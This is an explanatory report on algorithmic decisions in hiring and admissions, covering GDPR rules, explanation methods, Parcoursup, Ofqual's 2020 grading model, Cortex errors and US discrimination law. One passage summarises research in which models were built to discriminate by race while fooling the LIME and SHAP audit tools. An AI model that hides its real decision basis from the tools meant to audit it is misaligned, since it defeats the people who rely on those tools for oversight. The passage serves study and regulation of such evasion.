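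The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British firms have been able to make solely automated decisions on most legal grounds, with tight limits remaining for sensitive data such as health. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get human intervention. People also still have the right to ask about the logic behind the decision. British courts can consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but don't have to follow it.

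### Two ways to explain a score

A feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory. It starts from a comparison score, such as the average applicant's, and replaces the comparison values with the applicant's own, one at a time. Because the order of replacement can matter, SHAP averages each feature's effect over every possible order. These averages add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison score.

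A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar approach, which is to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result.

Suppose an employer scores would-be bookkeepers with this rule and rejects anyone below 60:

Score = 20 + 3 × years of experience + 0.4 × test mark − months out of work

One applicant has four years of experience, a test mark of 65 and a six-month gap. Her score is 20 + 12 + 26 − 6 = 52, so the employer rejects her. Several counterfactuals are true:

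- With a test mark of 85, she would have scored 60 and passed.
- With seven years of experience, she would have scored 61 and passed.
- With no gap, she would have scored 58 and still failed.
- With no gap and a test mark of 70, she would have scored 60 and passed.

Most people would find any of these easier to understand than the formula, and none of them reveals the whole formula. The second also lets her check for errors. If she has in fact worked for eight years, she knows the employer has the wrong data.

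### Why a true explanation can still mislead

The employer has to choose which counterfactual to send. A letter that mentions only the seven years of experience would be accurate, but she would not learn from it that the gap had lowered her score by six points, which is what she would most want to know if she had been ill during those months. It would probably also fall short of the Dun & Bradstreet standard, since she couldn't tell from it which of her data the employer had used. A letter listing all three factors would be much better.

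Attributions also require choosing whom to compare the applicant with. This table shows two explanations of the same 52 points, the first comparing her with the average applicant and the second with the average person hired.

| | Her value | Average applicant | Effect on her score | Average person hired | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 4 | 6 | −6 | 5 | −3 |
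| Test mark | 65 | 70 | −2 | 85 | −8 |
| Months out of work | 6 | 1 | −5 | 0 | −6 |
| Total score | 52 | 65 | −13 | 69 | −17 |

Experience is the biggest reason for her low score in the first comparison and the smallest in the second, while the reverse is true of the test mark. Both calculations are correct, and the scoring rule is about as simple as one can be. An employer that had to state its "principal reasons", as under Colorado's August draft, could pick whichever comparison gave the less awkward answer.

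More complicated models add further disagreements between explanation methods. Suppose a program gives a bonus of 10 points only to people who have both a certificate and a driving licence. SHAP credits each with 5 points. A method that removes one feature at a time credits each with 10, because removing either loses the whole bonus. Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular methods often disagree on real models, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

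A dishonest firm could even design its model to mislead explanation tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that decided by race on real cases but not on the artificial cases these two tools use as probes. The tools then often attributed the decisions to harmless features. A regulator should therefore want access to the system itself. Counterfactuals are easier to verify, because anyone with access can change the test mark to 85, run the program again and see whether the applicant passes.

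Even if the employer is honest and every explanation is accurate, the bookkeeper learns only how she got 52. She still doesn't know whether people who score 60 are better bookkeepers than people who score 52, and neither does the employer unless it has compared scores with later performance. A test that has nothing to do with bookkeeping is still invalid when its scores are explained correctly.

Explaining a score is also different from justifying what somebody did with it. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made this point to Colorado's regulator in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. In Thornhill's example, an employer requires twelve months of relevant experience and rejects an applicant whose record shows four. The applicant can then dispute the record, the way the employer applied the criterion, or the inference it drew. The bookkeeper could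 similarly ask why the cut-off is 60. The attribution doesn't explain that, because the employer chose the number.

European law also sets requirements for the quality of the score. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must oblige firms to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. Germany's rule on scoring requires the data to be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised method. A firm can't meet these requirements by sending a clear letter explaining its decision.

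### Is secrecy worth protecting?

One of the main reasons firms keep their models secret is that applicants could game them, which is a reasonable concern. If applicants learn that a program rewards a certain phrase, many will add it to their résumés, and the phrase will no longer help the firm tell them apart.

The risk that applicants will game a disclosed model depends on what the model measures. If applicants for a bookkeeping job learn that the test mark counts, they will study bookkeeping, which does the employer no harm as long as the test is good. If they learn that gaps in employment count, some will lie about dates, but an employer can check those. The risk is greatest for signals that are easy to fake. The pymetrics games reward playing like current staff, so an applicant who knew that the staff played cautiously could do the same without resembling them in any other way. The vendor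 of such a test has a good reason to keep its scoring secret, but employers should consider before buying it that the test stops working once applicants understand it.

The other reason for secrecy is that a vendor that has spent years building a model doesn't want competitors to copy it. Individual explanations do reveal information about the model. The bookkeeping rule has only four unknown numbers, a constant and three weights. Four suitably different applicants who knew it was a simple weighted sum could work out the whole rule with school algebra by pooling their data and exact scores. Explanations reveal a model with millions of parameters far more slowly, so explaining a decision to a rejected applicant poses the least risk to the vendors who have invested most.

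Under the EU's trade secrets directive, judges can also restrict access to documents and hearings that contain a firm's secrets, as long as at least one person from each side and their lawyers still have access. Cryptographers are working on ways for a firm to prove that it followed its rule without revealing the rule, even to a judge.

The argument for secrecy concerns a model's weights and code, but vendors sometimes apply it more broadly. A vendor can keep both secret and still publish how well its scores predicted performance and what share of each group passed. No competitor could rebuild the model from those figures.

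## What must universities disclose about how they rank applicants?

French universities must publish the criteria they use to rank applicants, but only once the year's admissions are over. They have had to do so since a students' union took them to court. Before that, they kept their formulas confidential to protect the secrecy of their selection committees' deliberations. Universities seldom have the commercial reasons for secrecy that vendors do. American universities have to tell applicants much less, although the federal government has demanded seven years of data on whom they admitted.

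### How Parcoursup ranks applicants

Since 2018, most applicants to French undergraduate courses have applied through a national website called Parcoursup. Each course ranks its own applicants and sends the ranking to the platform. The platform adjusts the ranking to meet quotas, for example for students on low-income grants, and makes offers in order. When an applicant turns down an offer, the place goes to the next person on the list.

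In 2018 the French government published the code of Parcoursup, the national admissions platform, so anyone can check how it treats an applicant ranked 301st on a course's list. The code doesn't show why she was ranked 301st, because the course decided her rank. Some courses produce a first ranking with a formula, which the students' union UNEF called a "local algorithm" in *L'opacité de la sélection sur Parcoursup devant le Conseil Constitutionnel* (2020).

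Suppose a law course gets 2,000 applications. It scores each applicant by weighting their French mark at 60 percent and their maths mark at 40 percent, and a committee reads the 300 highest-scoring files. The woman in 301st place might have been well inside the top 300 with a 50:50 split, so the local formula matters far more to her than the national code.

### The students' union goes to court

The student union UNEF asked universities for their local formulas and source code. In February 2019 a court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to hand over its formula, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order on 12 June 2019. Under the law that set up the new admissions procedure, a university met its duty to disclose algorithms once it told applicants that they could ask for the criteria and the reasons for their result. The Conseil d'État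 took this to mean that only applicants could ask, and only about their own applications after the university had decided, so the union had no right to the formula or source code.

UNEF then challenged the law itself. In a case about the University of La Réunion, which had never answered the union's request, the Conseil d'État (2020) asked the Conseil constitutionnel to rule on whether the law was constitutional. The union's lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, argued in AEF info's *le secret des délibérations est un leurre* ("the secrecy of deliberations is a decoy", 2020) that choosing a formula was not part of deliberating about applicants, so disclosing it would not reveal the deliberations.

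Mathonnet's argument is convincing for a formula that a committee fixes before it opens any files. It is weaker if the committee changes the weights after seeing the ranking, as it might if a strong applicant ranked surprisingly low. The judges accepted parliament's view that committees could not separate choosing the criteria from assessing each application.

But the Conseil constitutionnel, in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*, upheld the law only on condition that each institution publish a report when the national procedure ends. The judges relied on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which is part of the French constitution and lets society hold public officials to account. They decided that keeping everything from outsiders even after the admissions season would go too far. The table below shows who can now find out what, and when.

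| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Anyone | The knowledge and skills the course expects, and its general criteria |
| After a rejection | The rejected applicant, on request | The weight of the general criteria, any more specific criteria, and the reasons for the decision |
| After the national procedure ends | Anyone | The criteria the course actually used, and how far it relied on an algorithm |

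### How much the French reports reveal

UNEF and the government described the result very differently. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020), a press release from the day of the decision, announced that universities would have to make their algorithms public. The government, in a written answer on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, emphasised that committees could still withhold some documents, including those on any algorithm they used.

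The government's reading is closer to the text. The judges required institutions to publish their criteria and the extent to which they used an algorithm, but not the algorithm itself. The law course could probably comply by writing that it ranked applicants by their marks in French and maths and then read the best 300 files. Italy's Council of State had been much stricter a few months earlier, when it made the education ministry explain the whole formula that assigned teachers to schools. England's exam regulator also published far more about its grading algorithm that summer.

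The judges allowed this secrecy partly because a French university cannot base a decision exclusively on an algorithm. A committee and then the head of the institution must assess each application on its merits. Such individual assessment may be hard to believe for a course with 2,000 applicants. If a committee hardly ever departs from the formula's ranking, an applicant could use the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the ranking is the decision and that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of it. The French judges could not take that judgment into account because the European court issued it three years after their decision.

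Someone applying this spring can read last year's report, which helps only if the course has kept its criteria. Universities also don't have to show that the criteria work. The law course can report that it ranked applicants by their French marks without checking whether students with better French marks do better in law.

### American state laws mostly miss colleges

California's ADMT rules cover admissions decisions, but only those made by a "business" under the state's privacy law, which means an organisation run for profit. Stanford is a non-profit and the University of California is a public body, so neither has to give applicants a notice under these rules. The rules could cover a large for-profit college, though an exception for tools that only assess ability to perform might mean it doesn't have to offer an opt-out.

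The notice laws in Illinois and Connecticut concern employment. An Illinois university may therefore have to tell applicants for a lectureship that it uses AI to help choose between them, but that law does not require it to tell applicants for a degree.

Colorado's act covers colleges. It applies to decisions about "an education enrollment or an education opportunity", and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it extends to non-profits. But the Colorado General Assembly gave schools and colleges an easier way to comply. An institution subject to FERPA, the 1974 federal law on student records, can give the required notices and disclosures through its existing FERPA channels. It can also handle corrections and requests for reconsideration through its existing FERPA-compliant procedures for inspecting and amending records, as long as these include a reasonable way to ask.

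This arrangement makes sense for a student whom software has turned down for a scholarship, because she already has a right to see her records. It makes much less sense for rejected applicants, because FERPA gives rights over records only to people who are or have been students at the institution, and rejected applicants usually have never attended it. A college could argue that its FERPA process is enough, even though rejected applicants cannot use it. An applicant could reply that the act lets colleges choose a different channel for the disclosure but still requires them to disclose.

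The applicant's reading seems better, because otherwise the act would cover admissions without helping the people most likely to need it. Still, a college's lawyers could use the wording to argue against that reading, and only the Attorney General can enforce the act.

It is also unclear which tools would count. A Colorado college that copied Virginia Tech's AI essay reader could say that the AI only checks the human's work. But the AI's score helps determine whether a second person reads the essay, and that second reading can change an applicant's score and sometimes the outcome, so the AI's influence seems more than trivial.

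### The federal demand for admissions data

The federal government wants admissions data to find out whether colleges still consider race. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. On 7 August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Education to expand its data collection within 120 days to check that colleges were complying. The department added the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) to IPEDS, the surveys that colleges must complete to take part in federal student aid.

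According to Judge Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the survey requires selective four-year colleges to report data on all applicants, admitted students and enrolled students by race and sex. Colleges must also break the figures down by test scores, school grades, family income and parents' education. In the first year, they must supply the same data for the previous six years. A college that does not comply risks a fine of up to $71,545 per violation and the loss of federal student aid. The department has said that it may use the data to decide where to investigate discrimination.

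Seventeen states sued in March 2026. Saylor found that the department probably had the authority to collect the data and use it for enforcement. But on 3 April he blocked the survey for the 17 states' public institutions, because the department had probably introduced it unlawfully. It had skipped its usual review by a panel of experts to meet the President's deadline, and had changed the survey's templates twice after opening it. On 24 April, in his *Memorandum and Order on Motion of Intervenors for Preliminary Injunctive Relief*, he extended the block to about 178 more institutions, including Harvard, Stanford and Yale.

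Both orders are preliminary and left the survey in force for colleges outside the lawsuit. In September, *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges* (Garcia, 2026) still described it as a mandate that colleges would implement this year. The Justice Department separately sued Harvard for admissions records. A judge dismissed that suit on 2 November, but the government may refile it (Quinn, 2026, *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed—for Now*).

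The data that colleges did submit may not be very good. Alonso (2026), in *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome*, reports on a survey of 596 institutions by the Urban Institute (a think tank) and the Association for Institutional Research. Only 17 percent had all seven years of undergraduate data, and 87 percent said that ambiguous definitions had made the work harder. Some had not kept records on applicants who never enrolled, which would be needed to investigate rejections.

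### Why outcomes are not enough

ACTS asks whom a college admitted and what grades and scores they had. It does not ask for the college's formula, the weight it gives to essays, or whether software scored anything. Readers can easily misread the figures without this information.

Suppose a college admits 20 percent of applicants to engineering and 50 percent of applicants to the humanities, whatever their race. Two groups of 1,000 applicants have the same grades and test scores but apply to different subjects.

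| | Engineering applicants | Admitted | Humanities applicants | Admitted | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 160 | 200 | 100 | 26% |
| Group B | 200 | 40 | 800 | 400 | 44% |

The college treated both groups identically within each subject, yet Group B's overall admission rate is much higher. The department's original proposal broke down graduate applications by field of study but not undergraduate ones, so an official would have seen only the overall rates of 26 percent for Group A and 44 percent for Group B. A college that deliberately favoured Group B could report the same rates.

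These figures would be reasonable grounds for asking questions. Saylor similarly wrote that one of the main purposes of such data is to find patterns that suggest *possible* discrimination. To find out what happened, an investigator would need the college's admissions rule and a record of how the college applied it.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin published its method in a paper by Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, who built a model called GRADE to help the department handle a growing number of PhD applications. GRADE learned from the admissions committee's past decisions to predict how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. It gave reviewers a score and a list of the factors that most influenced the score. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on borderline cases, and the developers estimated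 that this cut total reviewing time by at least 74 percent.

The machine learning paper describing GRADE was unusually open, but applicants are unlikely to look there to learn how a department will read their files. The validation was also narrow. Comparing GRADE's predictions with the committee's decisions can show how well the model imitates the committee, but not whether the committee chose the people who would become the best researchers. If reviewers had undervalued applicants from little-known universities, a model trained on their decisions would tend to do the same, and this would raise its accuracy score.

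The department stopped using GRADE in 2020 and said the system had become hard to maintain. Critics had objected that it could reproduce past bias.

### Virginia Tech's essay reader

Virginia Tech told applicants about its AI essay reader before applications opened in August 2025, and explained how it uses the human and AI scores together. The university used to add a third reader only if two people's scores differed by more than four points out of twelve. The limit is now two points, so if one reader gives an essay 9 and the other gives it 6, another person reads it.

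The stricter limit helps only when the AI and the human make different mistakes. According to Fortune (2025), the university trained the model on past essays and its scoring rubric. If the human readers tended to overrate polished essays by applicants who had paid for coaching, the model may well have learned to overrate them too. The two scores would then agree, and no one would read the essay again.

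Virginia Tech (2025) says its researchers spent three years creating and testing the approach, and rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its public announcements contain no results from those tests. The university could publish how often the AI and the human disagree by more than two points, and whether this varies by group, without helping applicants game the model. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment there, told Fortune that unlike people, "The AI is consistent". That is a good reason to expect the system to be regular, but it is not evidence that the scores are valid.

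*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, a published study co-written by Louis Hickman, who leads Virginia Tech's research team, is an example of better evidence. Research assistants and admissions officers rated 3,131 application essays for seven personal qualities, and language models trained on these ratings reproduced them across demographic groups. The researchers then used the models to score the essays of 309,594 applicants, and the scores improved predictions of who would graduate within six years. They had therefore checked the models against an outcome after admission, which GRADE's developers had not done. But the study tested different models on a different task, so it does not validate the AI reader that Virginia Tech uses.

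### Wrong grades in Cortex

Hospitals use Cortex, a program made by the company Thalamus, to review medical graduates applying for residencies, the jobs in which new doctors train. The Association of American Medical Colleges has offered it free to every residency programme in its application service since July 2025. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, and the share of students who get "honors" in a core clinical course ranges from 5 percent at some schools to 99.9 percent at others. Cortex reads the grades from each transcript and shows where they fall in the school's distribution.

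In autumn 2025, Thalamus's Cortex software displayed some grades incorrectly. Thalamus confirmed this on 6 October in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) and gave more detail ten days later in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025). It attributed the mistakes to text-recognition errors on poorly scanned or misaligned transcripts. The original documents were correct and available, and reviewers could not use the extracted grades to filter, sort or automatically reject applicants. The company then compared the output of three ChatGPT models, checked it against about 20,000 grades, and reported that Cortex was now more than 99.3 percent accurate.

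An applicant has around seven core clinical grades, so if 0.7 percent of grades were wrong and the errors were spread randomly, about one applicant in 20 would have at least one wrong grade. In practice the errors probably cluster in badly scanned transcripts, so fewer applicants would be affected, but some of them would have several wrong grades. The error rate also measures only how accurately Cortex copies grades, not whether comparing students by percentile helps hospitals choose better doctors.

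Thalamus said it had received only 10 reports of errors, and that in every case the reviewing faculty had found the correct grade in the official documents. But reviewers could report only the wrong grades they noticed, so the reports left out the errors that could have harmed applicants. Applicants couldn't report errors either, because they couldn't see the grades that Cortex displayed.

The company did not email all the applicants, saying it had not wanted to cause "unnecessary panic or confusion". It also advised them against contacting residency programmes about their transcripts. It later apologised to those who would have liked wider communication, and promised a portal where applicants and medical schools could check the extracted grades, starting with the season that opened in July 2026.

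## What did full publication show about England's 2020 exam-grade algorithm?

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, published far more about its grading algorithm in 2020 than French universities have to publish about theirs, but still had to abandon the grades within four days. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) runs to more than 300 pages and includes the formulas, a worked example and the results of Ofqual's tests. Anyone with school maths and some patience can use it to follow how a pupil got a grade. For most pupils, the grade depended heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done.

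The government had cancelled that summer's A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at 18, because of the coronavirus pandemic. Universities make most of their offers to school leavers conditional on A-level grades, so pupils still needed grades.

### What Ofqual took from the teachers

For each subject, schools sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. The grades were generous. If Ofqual had awarded them unchanged, the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

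The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual also had research showing that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades. For most pupils, it therefore used the teachers' rankings and ignored their predicted grades.

### From a ranking to a grade

Ofqual's model worked in six main steps:

1. It took the school's results in the subject for the past three years and calculated the share of pupils who had got each grade or higher. Call this share C.
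2. It divided pupils nationally into ten bands by their average result in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and calculated how often pupils in each band went on to get each A-level grade. In Ofqual's example, 78.6 percent of the top band got an A or better, and 44.8 percent of the second band did.
3. It used these national rates to predict the share of this year's pupils who would reach each grade (q), and made the same prediction for the school's past pupils (p).
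4. It raised or lowered the school's past share according to the difference between the two predictions.
5. It gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
6. It converted each pupil's position into a notional mark and set grade boundaries nationally, so that each subject's overall results came out close to the national prediction.

The formula for the fourth step is:

P = C + r(q − p)

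P is the share of this year's class that should get a given grade or higher. r is the share of pupils with GCSE results on record, either in this year's class or in past years' classes, whichever share is lower. It shrinks the adjustment when the school has little data on its pupils' earlier results.

Suppose that 10 percent of a school's past pupils in history got an A or better, this year's class has stronger GCSE results that raise the prediction by 5 points, and r is 0.8. Then P = 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 percent. In a class of 25, that is 3.5 pupils. The top three get at least an A, and the fourth is exactly on the boundary. Whether she gets an A depends on the sixth step, and therefore on pupils at other schools.

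The adjustment reflects only changes in the pupils' earlier results, so q and p would not have changed if the school had hired an excellent history teacher in 2019.

### One school in Ofqual's example

Ofqual worked through the method for a school with 35 pupils in 2020 and 89 over the previous three years. The table shows the grades before the final national adjustment.

| Grade | Past share at this grade or higher | Predicted share this year | Ranks that get this grade |
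|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 7.9% | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1% | 22.7% | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 47.5% | 9–17 |
| C | 74.2% | 79.1% | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8% | 92.3% | 29–32 |
| E | 95.5% | 96.9% | 33–34 |
| U (ungraded) | 100% | 100% | 35 |

Ofqual made a small mistake in this example. It first gives the past share for an A as 19.1 percent, but uses 19.7 percent in the calculation a few pages later. Correcting the mistake doesn't change any pupil's grade, but readers can find it and check its effect only because Ofqual published the arithmetic.

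The pupil ranked 18th gets a C. She would have got a B if three of the school's past pupils had got a B instead of a C. This counterfactual explanation is precise and accurate, but it does not refer to her work.

The pupil ranked 35th gets a U because four of the 89 past pupils did. Her teacher might have been confident that the whole class would pass, but the formula does not use that opinion.

### The exemption for small classes

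A school's past results are a poor guide when few pupils took the subject, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured class size with the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry over the previous three years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Pupils got their teachers' grades if this figure was below 5, the model's grades if it was above 15, and a blend of the two if it was in between.

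For a school with a steady class size, the harmonic mean is one and a half times the class size. A class of three therefore kept all its teachers' grades, while a class of ten or more kept none. A class of eight has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades got 30 percent of the weight. If the teachers put half of that class at A or better and the model predicted 30 percent, the combined figure was 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 36 percent.

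Because the teachers' grades were generous, the exemption helped pupils in subjects with small classes. Of the schools teaching A-level Latin, 72 percent had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 9 percent of those teaching maths. The share of Latin pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In maths the difference was 0.4 points.

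The exemption also seems to have favoured private schools. The share of their grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, to 48.6 percent, while the share at sixth-form and further education colleges rose by 0.3 points, to 20.8 percent. Ofqual noted that these changes vary between types of school every year, and its table does not separate the effect of class size. But private schools tend to have smaller classes than colleges, so the exemption probably explains much of the difference between the two increases.

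Ofqual had expected the exemption to raise results. It considered lowering everybody else's grades to compensate, but decided that this would be unfair to pupils in large classes. That decision was reasonable for the grades themselves, but popular university courses have limited places, so a pupil at a large college could still lose out when pupils elsewhere got more generous grades.

### How accurate was the model?

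Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results from earlier years' data, then comparing the predictions with pupils' actual grades. This table shows a selection of the 55 A-level subjects.

| Subject | Exactly right | Right to within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| German | 42.1% | 87.0% |
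| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

The model was most accurate in history, but even there it gave the wrong grade to about 15,000 of the 47,044 pupils in the test. In maths, it was wrong for about 33,000 of 83,898.

The real accuracy in 2020 could have been lower still, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings from 2019 and ranked the pupils by their real exam marks instead. The test therefore assumed that teachers would rank every class exactly as the exam would have. But Ofqual also ran the test without the small-class exemption, which makes Italian and German look worse than they should. In 2020, many of those pupils would have got their teachers' grades, whose accuracy nobody could test.

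Ofqual argued that the model's accuracy was broadly comparable to that of normal marking, because two examiners often disagree about a grade too. This comparison is weak because examiners disagree about something the pupil wrote, and the pupil can ask for a second opinion on it, whereas the model assigned grades without any work to assess.

The errors also mattered more to some pupils than the averages suggest. Ofqual found them to be unbiased, meaning that the model was about as likely to predict too many high grades for a school as too few. But a school can get the right number of A grades even when two of its pupils have been given each other's grades. Strong pupils at schools with poor records had the most to lose. If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years and the 2020 class had similar GCSE results to earlier classes, the formula predicted no A* grades, however good the best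 pupil was.

Ofqual compared eleven versions of the model and said it chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting protected groups. But in Ofqual's own figures, at least one rival was slightly more accurate in each of the four A-level subjects used for the comparison, by between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points. Ofqual's other reasons for its choice were sound. The model was easier for four exam boards to run identically, and its errors were less related to pupils' backgrounds than those of its closest rival.

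### Results day and the withdrawal

Pupils got their A-level grades on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2 percent. About 25,000 fell by two grades or more. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 percent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a pupil who needed three As could still miss a university place with two As and a B. UCAS, the university admissions service, said that 15,000 pupils had lost their first-choice place on these grades.

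Overall, results were better than in 2019, with 27.6 percent of grades at A or above, up from 25.2 percent. Many pupils were angry anyway, because they compared their grades with the ones their teachers had expected.

The day after the results came out, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, to review the models. The society later cited "significant inconsistencies" in the results (Royal Statistical Society, *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models*, 2021). It had offered to help build the algorithm months earlier, but withdrew when it saw the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted its experts to sign. Its vice-president, Sharon Witherspoon, said the lack of transparency had "threatened to undermine public trust in statistics and their use" (AOL, *Statistical models used to award exam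 results to be reviewed*, 2020).

Lawyers and politicians also objected to the grades on legal grounds. Lord Falconer, Labour's shadow attorney general, argued that the formula broke the 2009 act that governs Ofqual, because the act requires grades to give a reliable indication of pupils' knowledge, skills and understanding. Labour also said that pupils had no proper way to appeal, and that reusing schools' past results would discriminate against protected groups. The education secretary had promised on 12 August that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published the conditions for these appeals three days later and suspended them within hours.

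On 17 August, Ofqual dropped the model and went back to the teachers' grades, though pupils kept the model's grade if it was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Regulators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had built similar models and also went back to the teachers' grades. Students had been preparing to sue, but Ofqual withdrew the model before any court could rule.

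### Was the algorithm sound?

The algorithm was regular in that Ofqual wrote the rule down, required all the exam boards to apply it in the same way, and documented even obscure exceptions, such as how to place pupils who had not been taught at the school. The dispute that followed was almost entirely about the rule itself, not whether the boards had applied it correctly.

Whether the algorithm was valid depends on what one thinks it measured. It probably forecast quite well how many pupils at a large school would get each grade. But universities and employers read an A-level grade as a statement about one person's knowledge of one subject, and the model's only evidence of that was a teacher's ranking. An employer would have a similar problem if it scored job applicants by how well previous hires from the same university had performed. The scores might be right on average, but the employer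 would struggle to justify a low score to a good applicant whose university's previous hires had done badly.

Nobody knows whether the algorithm was lawful. Falconer's argument looks strong, since the model awarded grades with no evidence of a pupil's knowledge beyond the teacher's ranking. Ofqual could have answered that the minister had directed it to keep results in line with earlier years, and that no better evidence existed once the exams were cancelled. A judge might also have had to decide whether a grade based on that ranking was "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

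### What outsiders might have caught

Ofqual had told schools in May that it would use three years of A-level results, but it did not publish the full method before results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) gives several reasons for this across the four nations, including limited time, a wish not to make pupils anxious, and concern that teachers would change the grades they submitted.

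The last reason was good until early June, when schools sent in their grades and rankings. After that, teachers could no longer adjust anything, and results day was still about two months away. Ofqual was still settling some details in June, but it could have published a draft in July.

A reader could have spotted the worst problem without any data. Putting a zero into the formula for C shows that a school with no recent A* grades could get one only if its intake had improved. The U for the last pupil in the class would have been just as easy to find. Anyone who knew that private schools have smaller classes would have seen that the small-class exemption was likely to help those schools.

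Outside statisticians could also have questioned the assumption of perfect rankings. Schools send universities predicted grades every year, so testers could have ranked the 2019 pupils by those predictions and measured how much accuracy the model lost. Predicted grades would have left many ties, but would have been more realistic than rankings based on the exam results.

Ofqual could have done the simplest check without outsiders. It had every teacher's grade and every calculated grade before results day, so it could have listed the roughly 1,400 results that were three or more grades below the teacher's and asked the schools about them. This would at least have found the cases that newspapers were certain to find, though it might not have kept the model in use, because most of the pupils who lost a university place had probably lost a single grade.

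### What the official review concluded

The Office for Statistics Regulation published its review in March 2021. The review deliberately did not judge whether any regulator had done well or badly. It also did not examine individual pupils' results, as the office's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020) makes clear, so it couldn't settle whether a particular pupil's grade had been wrong.

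The review found that the teams acted with integrity under severe time pressure, and that a statistical model was always going to struggle to win public confidence for this task. It also found that the regulators had not fully communicated how uncertain the results were, and that there was limited agreement among statisticians about the method. Staff did little to check individual grades because they expected appeals to deal with any problems. The reviewers thought the outcry over pupils whose grades differed sharply from their teachers' predictions was foreseeable, and that regulators should look into such cases as part of quality assurance.

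The review noted that the regulators' analyses had shown no widening of the gaps between richer and poorer pupils, but that many people believed poorer pupils had lost out. Both can be true, because if a bright pupil at a struggling college loses a grade and a weaker classmate gains one, the college's average and the gap stay the same.

In January 2021, with that year's exams cancelled, the education secretary had already said that "we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that other public bodies would avoid useful models for fear of a similar backlash. It recommended joint leadership on models across government, a directory of guidance, advice on testing whether the public would accept a model, and clear accountability between the ministers who commission models and the officials who build them. It also wanted bodies developing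 important models to consult the National Statistician. It urged openness about models and their limitations, but none of its five recommendations would require a public body to publish a model before using it.

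## What does discrimination law accept as proof that a selection tool is justified?

Ofqual withdrew its grades before an English court could decide whether they were lawful. American courts have been ruling on selection tools since 1971, and they look for evidence that the tool is related to the job. In 2026 the federal government argued that courts should presume almost any tool is job-related, and withdrew its own guidelines on how to prove it. Several states have moved in the opposite direction.

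### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, used to keep its Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It required a high school diploma for its better jobs, and it added two aptitude tests on the day that Title VII, the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at much higher rates than white ones, yet employees hired before the company imposed them were doing the same work well without a diploma or a test score.

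In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company's high school diploma and aptitude test requirements because neither had been shown to be significantly related to successful job performance, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

Suppose a call-centre company uses software to score résumés, and the software passes 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants. A rejected Black applicant who sues would go through three steps:

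1. She has to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity. If the company also used a typing test, she must show that the software was responsible. She need not work out which feature of the résumés did it if the parts of the software can't be separated for analysis.
2. The company then has to prove that the software is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
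3. If the company succeeds, she can still win by proving that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, such as a short test in handling calls that predicts performance equally well and has a smaller disparity.

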